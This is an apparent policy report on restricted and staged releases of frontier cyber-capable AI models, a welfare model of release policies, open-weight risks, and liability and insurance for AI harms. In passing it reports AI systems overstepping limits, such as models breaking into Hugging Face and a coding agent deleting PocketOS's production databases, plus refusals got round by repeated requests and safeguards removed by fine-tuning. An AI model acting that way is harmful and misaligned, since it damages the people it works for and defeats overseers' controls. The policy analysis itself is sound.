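Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for a much shorter time. It announced the model on 30 September and first released it to members of its Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders early access to advanced models. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that only approved teams within each organisation could use it, and that they could not resell or share access.

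Two weeks later Google released Argon to developers and businesses worldwide, and to individuals with a paid subscription. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted that free Gemini users still couldn't get it. That restriction seems to have more to do with price than safety. According to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*, the cheaper of the two subscriptions costs $20 a month in the United States, which is unlikely to deter a criminal.

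Google kept some restrictions. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reported that vetted defenders get a version with specialised cyber abilities, and that Google would admit hundreds more organisations to Fairwind. Like its two competitors, Google therefore ended up with a general model for paying customers and a more permissive one for people it has checked.

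| Model | First outside users | What the developer restricted | What happened to the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Chosen partners that maintain important software | The whole model | A similar model went on general release after nine weeks, with new safeguards; vetted users kept a more permissive version |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers | A version with fewer refusals | OpenAI introduced a successor and kept the most permissive access restricted |
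| GPT-Rosalind | Approved US business customers | A specialised biology model | OpenAI opened applications worldwide after five months but still vets every organisation |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Approved teams in Google's Fairwind Program | The whole model | Paying customers got the general version after two weeks; the cyber version stayed restricted |

Two weeks may be enough for testers to report problems with a model, but it is short for defenders, who have to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes to everyone who uses the software. If Argon's general version had posed a serious cyber danger without further safeguards, a two-week head start would have done little to reduce it. Google's continuing limits on the cyber version probably matter more than the head start.

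### The charge of marketing

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". He thought the caution was warranted in this case, but it is reasonable to suspect a publicity motive. Restricting a model draws attention to how powerful it is, and outsiders can't try it to check the company's description.

Anthropic benefited commercially too. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access also let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their most capable cyber models while both were considering a stock market listing.

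Some of Anthropic's claims can be checked, however, and they hold up well. Willison found that the OpenBSD project had fixed the flaw on 25 March, and that the code was indeed 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of widely used open-source software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on Linux, said AI-written security reports had suddenly gone from worthless to good. Daniel Stenberg, who works on the data-transfer tool curl, said he was spending hours a day on such reports. They were talking about AI tools in general, so their accounts support the trend Anthropic described more than its specific claims about Mythos.

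Anthropic also published results that made the model look less impressive, including its failures against the industrial control system and the well-configured sandbox. Restricting the model cost Anthropic money. It gave away credits, although these cost less to provide than their face value, and it probably lost part of its lead over competitors. A company that only wanted publicity could have issued the same warning and sold the model to everyone.

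Competitors' behaviour is weaker evidence. OpenAI and Google restricted their own cyber models, but they could have done so because they saw the same danger or because they were copying a sales technique. Their test results are more informative. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reported that Google's specialised model scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview had scored 83% in April. Google's model came out in September, so a competitor caught up on at least this test within about five months, which fits Anthropic's warning that such abilities would soon spread.

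A restricted model isn't always more capable than the ordinary version. OpenAI said it had trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every cyber test.

Anthropic offered the model to selected customers from the first day and put a comparable one on general release once it had safeguards it considered good enough, so "too dangerous to release" is misleading. It had judged that general release without those safeguards was too dangerous. That narrower claim is more plausible, and the evidence suggests that Anthropic did not invent the danger, though nobody can know how much harm an unrestricted release in April would have caused.

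### Who chooses the trusted users

Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI kingmakers because their decisions can determine which security companies succeed. A company with access to their models may find flaws and build products that its competitors can't match. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, about an article in *TIME*, raised the question of who should govern access to models such as Mythos and GPT-Rosalind.

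Anthropic chose Glasswing partners whose software many others rely on. This is sensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, but outsiders can't check how well Anthropic applied the criterion. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted that Anthropic had not named the partners it added in June or their countries. Secrecy may protect partners from attackers looking for an account to steal, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether Anthropic favoured better customers over more important organisations.

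Commercial ties with the first users are hard to avoid. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also provide Anthropic's model to other participants through their cloud services. Any reasonable list would have included them, because they maintain software that a large part of the world uses. Google's programme has a similar overlap. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, and Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the first members as a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. If being a customer helps an organisation get in, a hospital that uses another company's cloud has a reason to switch that is unrelated to the quality of the service.

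OpenAI objects to hand-picking defenders, writing that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to rely instead on objective criteria and automated identity checks, which is fairer to small companies it has never heard of. But an identity check only establishes who someone is, so OpenAI still has to judge what they intend to do. The higher levels of its own programmes depend on such judgements. For GPT-Rosalind, staff must decide whether a research project has a clear public benefit, which scientists and the public often disagree about.

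Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, bringing together companies and governments, might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Toh and Jain make a broader proposal after comparing three ways of deciding which models need restricted access and on what terms. Developers can decide quickly, but nobody verifies their decisions. Regulators have more authority but tend to be slow and to use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluators, with an international standards body that would publish the criteria and the evidence required, much as another body does for internet protocols.

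An independent body would have less reason to favour paying customers. But it would struggle to vet hundreds of thousands of applicants, and delays would leave honest defenders waiting while attackers looked for other tools. It might do better to set the criteria, audit a sample of decisions and hear appeals, leaving routine checks to the developers. At present, OpenAI's help page for GPT-Rosalind directs applicants with questions about a decision to the notice they received and, if that is unclear, to OpenAI's own support staff.

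## Which users a restriction delays

A developer that admits only vetted users keeps everyone else waiting, including many defenders. A small hospital's IT department may never apply for trusted access. No developer would knowingly admit a hostile intelligence agency, but the agency can try to steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or switch to another country's model.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modeled this problem mathematically. A restriction gains time only if it delays the people who would do harm, so its value depends on how long each group of users waits and what that group would have done with the AI model.

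### Attackers, defenders and four release policies

Commey starts with a laboratory that has finished an AI model useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can look for another way to get the same capability. Opportunistic attackers mostly can't, but their numbers grow when access is cheap and easy. Defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect software, often with little money.

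The laboratory has four options. With controlled access, it keeps the AI model on its own servers or admits only approved users. With a defender-first window, selected defenders get access immediately, and the laboratory publishes the weights when the window closes. It can also publish the weights at once, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions.

Commey ranks these policies by social welfare:

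W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit of a policy, H is the yearly harm, and ρ is the discount rate, set at 0.35 a year. I is the one-off harm from irreversible losses, such as the spread of copied weights. Part of H comes from the gap between what attackers and defenders can do, and that part grows faster as the gap widens. The rest comes from opportunistic misuse.

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each look for a substitute, another model or tool that gives them the same capability. T_S is the time until the attackers have one, and T_D is the time until the defenders do. A substitute only has to be good enough for the task. For example, weaker models matched the Fable 5 output that was in dispute when the US government suspended that model in June.

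Both times are random, with constant rates λ_S for sophisticated attackers and λ_D for defenders, so the chance of having a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. At those rates, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute within a year.

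When an attacker can obtain a capability by several separate routes, the routes' rates of success add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker would need four years on average to steal the weights, four to copy the model's abilities from its answers, and two to obtain a comparable foreign model. The combined rate is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1 a year, so the average wait is one year. If the developer made theft impossible, the average wait would grow to 16 months.

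Attackers may be faster simply because they try harder. In Commey's model, each group puts more effort into the search when access is worth more to it or effort costs it less. A ransomware gang expects to profit from a better tool, while a volunteer who maintains a free program usually doesn't.

### How much access each side loses

Commey's first proposition measures a group's access over time, again counting later years for less:

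A = λ ÷ [ρ(λ + ρ)]

Immediate and permanent access would be worth 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. At the baseline rates, controlled access leaves attackers with 2.09 discounted years and defenders with 1.90, so attackers lose 0.77 and defenders lose 0.95. Defenders lose more on average whenever attackers find substitutes at a higher rate than defenders do (λ_S > λ_D). At the baseline rates, defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

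A policymaker may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. According to Proposition 2, immediate release adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability at time t, where q is how useful the AI model is to that group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. After a year, that chance is 39% for attackers and 50% for defenders, so release helps defenders more if the AI model is equally useful to both.

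The result can reverse if the AI model is more useful to attackers than to defenders. Release adds more to defenders only if q_D ÷ q_S is greater than e^(−(λ_S − λ_D)t). Commey's baseline makes the model slightly more useful to attackers, at 1.10 against 0.95. With those values, attackers gain more from release at any date in roughly the first seven months and defenders gain more after that, so the same figures can support opposite conclusions depending on the time horizon.

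### Why a longer wait for defenders doesn't settle the matter

Even a restriction that delays defenders more than attackers can prevent a lot of harm. At the baseline rates, if harm is proportional to attackers' access, controlled access prevents 27% of the discounted harm that sophisticated attackers would do after immediate release. It also keeps out most opportunistic attackers. They have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the full benefit of the AI model.

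Proposition 3 compares these effects. As sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster, controlled access prevents less of their harm, and the case for release improves. If there is a tipping point, it lies at this rate:

λ_S = ρθ ÷ (1 − θ)

θ is the amount by which release would fall short of controlled access if sophisticated attackers could never get a substitute, divided by the total harm those attackers would do with immediate access. Release becomes the better policy once λ_S exceeds about 0.53 a year if θ is 0.6, or 1.4 a year if θ is 0.8. Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 lies between these two thresholds.

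How soon sophisticated attackers get a substitute may not affect whether controlled access or release is better. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, controlled access is better even when those attackers get a substitute immediately. Release is better even when they never get one, if wider access has large enough benefits.

Commey's fourth proposition concerns the extra protection that comes from many independent people working on different software. The more productive this work is, the lower the tipping point, provided that

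(1 − f) × n_B > [λ_D ÷ (λ_D + ρ)] × n_C

where n_B and n_C are the shares of defenders that release and controlled access reach, and f is the work lost because safeguards get in defenders' way. The baseline easily meets this condition, with 0.87 on the left and 0.12 on the right. But Commey assumed that release reaches all defenders and controlled access reaches 18% of them. A defender who downloads the weights and never uses them adds no protection.

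Release can also help attackers more than defenders from the start. With λ_S at 0.2 and λ_D at 1.5, it adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' expected capability after a year as to defenders'. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the AI model does not deprive it of that capability. The restriction is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough misuse by others to outweigh what defenders lose.

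### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window is an attempt to delay only the attackers. Defenders benefit from the head start if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the window lasts for time τ, Proposition 5 gives the chance of success:

P = [μ ÷ (μ + λ_S)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

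With μ at 4 a year and λ_S at 0.95, the first factor is 0.808. The second factor is 0.710 for a three-month window, which gives a 57% chance, and 0.916 for a six-month window, which gives 74%. But 4 is the top of the main range Commey tested. The baseline is 2.5, and defenders could be even slower than that.

| Deployment rate a year | Average time to deploy | Three-month window | Six-month window | Window of any length |
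|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months | 57% | 74% | 81% |
| 2.5 | 5 months | 42% | 60% | 72% |
| 1 | 12 months | 20% | 32% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 10% | 18% | 34% |

The last column is an upper limit because, even if a developer postpones public release forever, attackers will sometimes find a substitute before defenders finish. Very short windows do badly even with fast defenders. A two-week window, the length of Google's restriction on Gemini 4 Argon, would give 14% at the fastest rate in the table.

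The formula treats defenders as one representative organisation and omits faulty repairs and leaks from the selected users. Both omissions make a window look better than it would be in practice. Commey recommends tying public release to milestones, such as tested repairs for the most important software, rather than to a date. If attackers find substitutes very quickly and the head start is the only benefit, the best window shrinks towards zero.

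### What the ranking depends on

At Commey's baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years has the highest welfare score, −1.067. Safeguarded open weights score −1.112, controlled access −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The 1.72-year length means little, because Commey capped the window at two years and the result is close to that cap.

These inputs are assumptions, so Commey also varied thirteen of them together, testing 2,048 combinations across chosen ranges. Safeguarded open weights ranked first in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. How quickly attackers find substitutes mattered, but other inputs mattered at least as much.

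| Input | Controlled access ranks first when the input is in its lowest quarter | When it is in its highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Attackers' speed in finding substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| One-off losses from a controlled system, such as a break-in at the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |

The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the odds that a policy is right. When Commey widened the ranges, controlled access came first in 32.3% of combinations and safeguarded weights in 33.4%. With narrower ranges, controlled access came first in only 7.7%.

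Much of the baseline case for open weights comes from benefits unrelated to delay, such as privacy, competition and local control. Commey assumes that open weights provide more of these benefits, which adds 0.74 to the score of safeguarded weights relative to controlled access. Safeguarded weights lead by only 0.35, and without the assumed benefits, all else unchanged, controlled access would rank first of the four. Someone who accepts the whole argument about delay can therefore still prefer controlled access.

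### How soon attackers can get a substitute

Commey didn't estimate the two rates from data, and nobody seems to have measured them. The best evidence concerns one route, the publication of a comparable open-weight model. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put these models' lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag for AI capabilities in general at four to eight months.

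For the July analysis, AISI gave each AI model five attempts at 70 short security tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the simulation as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the simulation result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and the networks had no active defenders.

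Open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. DeepSeek's model also occasionally refused one of the short tasks, and AISI got round this by repeating the request a few times.

A lag of this length suggests that attackers may be faster than in Commey's baseline. If they wait six months on average, λ_S is 2 a year, and a six-month window succeeds 63% of the time instead of 74%, even with the fastest defenders in the table above. But an attacker's wait can differ from the lag between two release dates, because some attackers will steal a model sooner and others will need months to learn to use one they have downloaded.

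The lag also may not hold for the most dangerous abilities. AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones released before Mythos Preview, and it warned that the result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that came next. AISI and its US counterpart later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

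Competitors' closed models caught up sooner. AISI counted both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, and dated both to April 2026, though it gave no direct comparison. By September, Google's specialised cyber model had outscored Mythos Preview on one test. These models are imperfect substitutes for an attacker, who still has to defeat the developer's safeguards or take over a vetted user's account. They are more useful to defenders whom Anthropic turned away, since OpenAI or Google may grant them access.

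Open-weight releases also complicate Commey's assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. When a company publishes weights, both can download them on the same day, but they may not be equally able to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for Kimi K3. A state agency can afford those much more easily than a small hospital.

Sometimes a restriction delays a defender directly. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Commey points out that this is one incident without a controlled comparison, and doesn't show that open weights would have prevented the break-in.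 Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open-weight model ready for emergencies.

### How fast defenders repair software

The early repair figures from Project Glasswing are discouraging. By 2 November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

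Anthropic (2026) reports a higher number of repairs on its dashboard, 629 of 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains the difference between the two counts. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a repair, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

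The larger figure is the better measure of repairs, and it means maintainers have repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, compared 217 with 37,966 possible flaws, which is too harsh because most of those have not been independently checked. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck instead took the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first, which would make a head start less useful.

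If the average report had been waiting three months, the 12% figure roughly implies that maintainers were repairing flaws at a rate of about 0.5 a year, the bottom row of the window table. At that rate, a six-month head start would succeed only 18% of the time. The real rate could be higher if most reports were recent. The effective rate could also be lower, because users may not have installed the repairs that were released.

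Organisations that repair their own software seem to be much faster. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners and doesn't show how many flaws they fixed. Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

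CyberScoop reported Anthropic's statement that business customers outside the programme had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a security tool built on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could use. This supports Commey's point about wider participation. The comparison with open-source projects isn't quite fair, though, because a company can order its own programmers to fix a flaw, while outsiders who report flaws to open-source projects have to rely on volunteers agreeing to fix them.

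Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step in handling possible flaws in open-source software. By October it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. Thirty-four Anthropic reports on curl had become public. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as low severity. The other nine were still awaiting assessment.

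Opening the AI model to more people could make this worse if they mostly send in more reports. A longer window might not help much unless someone pays for more people to check and repair the flaws.

### The case against open weights

Publishing the weights removes the wait for everyone who can run them, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that attackers may benefit more. An attacker needs only one way in that the defender has failed to guard. If a company runs 50 programs, each with a serious flaw, and repairs 95% of them before attackers get the same AI model, two or three programs are still vulnerable.

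Attackers can also make better use of an unreliable tool. If an AI-written attack fails, they can usually try again, but a hospital can't install an AI-written repair that might shut down its network. Zhang cites early polling of experts that leans towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. Defenders have some advantages too, since they can inspect private code and a single good repair can protect everyone who installs it. But using these advantages takes time, which defenders don't have if a developer publishes the weights immediately.

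Safeguards offer limited protection once a model's weights are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which attackers restored supposedly erased knowledge by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. A skilled team can publish the altered version, and people without those skills can then download it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) illustrates how little a licence can do by citing allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence.

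Tse and colleagues therefore recommend stricter capability thresholds for open weights than for hosted models. They want developers to test what a model could do after a well-funded attacker trained it further, instead of testing only the version they plan to publish. The most durable protection they identify is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, although a user can still supply some of it later. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, whose support for stricter thresholds is notable because it publishes open-weight models itself.

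Removable safeguards are still worth having if the harm they prevent is greater than the protection and other benefits lost. Sophisticated attackers will strip them out, but many opportunistic attackers won't bother or won't know how. Commey assumes as a baseline that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' protective work by 13%.

### Measuring risk against substitutes

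The main reply to the case against open weights is that a release should be compared with what attackers can already get. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made this argument in 2024, and Tse and colleagues accept it in part. If an open-weight model can do only what cheap, accessible tools already do, publishing it adds little risk, and withholding it mostly deprives honest users.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Zhang notes that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot already performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Judging by that test at least, withholding it would have denied attackers very little.

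The same reasoning supports restricting a model that is well ahead. Publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have given attackers new cyber abilities, since no open-weight model AISI had tested by July matched it. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that are more capable than the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well below that level. The argument from substitutes therefore can't justify a general rule for or against open weights.

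Comparing a model's risk with that of available substitutes also has a weakness when developers do it repeatedly, because each published model becomes a substitute against which the next developer measures its own. If ten releases in a row each add 5% to the existing risk, every developer can truthfully say that its contribution was small, yet the total rises by 63%. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing this cumulative effect periodically. Zhang adds that developers often struggle to agree on the baseline.

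Developers can also release a model in stages and publish the weights last. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights eleven days later, which left little time for repairs. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access to the hosted version. It published the weights once its safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. That order gives the developer a chance to stop before publishing the weights, which is irreversible. To give defenders a real head start as well, Z.AI would also have to wait for their repairs, as Commey recommends.

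## Passing the cost of harm to others

Giving outsiders access to a model may lead to harm even if the developer chooses them carefully, and somebody has to pay for that harm. The developer can arrange in advance for others to cover part of the cost through contracts, insurance or a promise of public money.

Transferring the cost of harm changes who pays, but it reduces harm only if whoever ends up paying can make the developer more careful. Without a transfer, the victims bear the loss first. If an AI model breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital pays for its own repairs unless it can identify who was responsible, win in court and collect the money.

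### Contracts between developer, cloud host and customer

A frontier model often reaches its users through several companies. The developer supplies the model, a cloud company runs it, and a business customer builds it into a product. Their contracts divide any losses among them. Usage terms forbid certain uses and typically cap what the developer owes if the model fails. An indemnity is a promise to pay specified claims made against another party.

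Suppose, with invented numbers, that an online shop's AI agent deletes customer orders, causing the shop to lose $10 million, and that the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, or $200,000. The shop bears the other $9.8 million. This gives it a strong reason to limit what the agent can access, but it can't retrain the model. The developer could retrain the model but has little financial reason to, apart from the fear of losing customers.

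An indemnity can move the cost back to the developer. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its models' output. Microsoft's promise applied only if customers kept its built-in filters on, so both sides had a reason to be careful.

Contracts bind only those who sign them. If the shop's agent breaks into a hospital, the hospital can sue both companies and is not bound by any cap they agreed on. An indemnity between the companies determines which of them bears the loss, but it covers only as much as the company that gave it can pay.

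### Insurance, reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

A liability insurer pays claims against its customer up to a limit, in return for a premium. The developer still bears the deductible, anything above the limit and anything the policy excludes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers it all but guaranteed that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Much of what frontier developers fear most falls under these exclusions.

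Insurers pass part of their risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. This lets an insurer sell larger policies, but it leaves part of any loss with a company that is one step further from the developer and depends on the insurer to check the developer's precautions.

A catastrophe bond moves the loss to investors, who earn interest on the money they put up but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has used such bonds for earthquake cover. Investors need a clear trigger, and AI accidents have no measure comparable to an earthquake's magnitude. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident even in ordinary insurance. Bondholders would also find it hard to inspect a developer's safety work, so a bond would probably do little to make the developer more careful.

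### What insurers would cover in 2026

Most insurance cover for AI risks is unintended. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to rewrite them.

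In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI from general liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

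A filing allows an insurer to exclude AI from its coverage, but the insurer might not do so. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reported that AIG told a state regulator it had no immediate plans to exclude AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called the exclusions a backward step and said it would advise clients to leave insurers that imposed them.

Cyber insurers have moved the other way. Leading ones now state that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). But a customer with $5 million of cover might get only $500,000 for an AI claim, and policies usually pay only if someone has broken in. In April a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. A standard cyber policy might have paid nothing because nobody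 had broken in.

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models. Bloomberg Law found that some of the new policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, while others exclude systems the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain how a frontier model works, so a policy with that exclusion could be almost useless to the model's developer.

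AI developers have little insurance compared with the harm they describe. OpenAI had about $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025 and was considering using investors' money for claims above that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*. Anthropic was already using its own funds for a $1.5 billion settlement.

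A year later, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in its stock market filing that a catastrophic incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the warning. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal* (in an article also carried by Hindustan Times) that the largest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but it doesn't exist.

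### When a developer is liable

A liability policy pays only if the developer is legally responsible. Under negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Section 230, a 1996 US law, largely protected older internet companies from claims over what their users posted. Moody's Analytics thinks it may protect AI companies less, since their models help create the content.

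The European Union extended its strict product liability rules to software in 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to apply them. The rules compensate only individuals, so a company would have to rely on other law if an AI model damaged its network.

In the United States, the Trump administration embraced legal liability as a way of enforcing AI safety, which Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected to cause conflict over who would pay. Members of Congress made several proposals in 2026:

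- In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would expose developers to both negligence and strict liability claims. It would also stop companies from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026).
- Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care while overriding state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September.
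- Later that month, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for companies that make or use advanced models, according to Grande (2026), in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.
- In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, described the bill.

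Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* said in October that none of the competing bills was likely to advance soon. Trahan's proposal is meant most directly to help people like the hospital's managers, who have no contract with the developer. But even a victim who wins a lawsuit may not be able to collect damages.

### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and $1 billion of insurance, and a court holds it liable for all of the $50 billion of harm its model caused. The insurer pays $1 billion, the developer pays $20 billion and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the remaining $29 billion. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the developer can sell its assets at full value and has no other creditors. Much of an AI company's value is in its staff, who can leave, and its software.

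Lawyers call such a developer judgment-proof. It takes too little care because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose the accident has a 1% chance each year, and a precaution costing $150 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution prevents an average of $250 million of harm a year (0.5% of $50 billion), so it is well worth the cost. But the developer's own expected loss falls by only $100 million (0.5% of $20 billion). Even if its insurer lowers the premium to match the smaller risk, the developer saves just $5 million more, so a developer that considers only its own costs won't pay for the precaution.

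More insurance could change that decision, provided the premium falls when the developer takes the precaution:

| Insurance | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Victims bear | Developer's yearly saving from the $150 million precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion | $29 billion | $105 million |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $200 million |
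| $30 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | nothing | $250 million |

Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, spread over several policies. That would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile, although victims would still lose $10 billion. But the developer has no reason to buy so much insurance voluntarily, because its premiums would protect victims from losses that it would not have to pay for if it went bankrupt. This is the main argument for making insurance compulsory.

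Trout cites some evidence that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they cause, and that compulsory insurance can help. The evidence comes from studies of environmental damage, including one of oil drilling.

The largest AI developers have far more money than the one in the example. Trout concluded in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb a $20 billion liability, but that several start-ups probably couldn't, with Anthropic a possible exception. Anthropic has since become much richer, with $131 billion on hand by October 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is enough on paper to pay for $50 billion of harm, but Anthropic had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so it would have to pay any court award alongside other large bills. For a developer with that much money, the problem begins when harm exceeds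 roughly $130 billion, while a smaller company with a comparable model would reach its limit at a much lower amount.

### State backing and the nuclear precedent

When private insurers won't cover a loss, a government can promise to cover it with taxpayers' money. Early in the First World War, the British government took financial responsibility for merchant ships sunk by the enemy, because trade might otherwise have stopped. Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* cites this precedent in discussing similar proposals for cyberattacks. Some industry officials now want a government backstop for AI. A developer that expects the government to pay has less reason to be careful, unless the government charges for its promise or attaches conditions.

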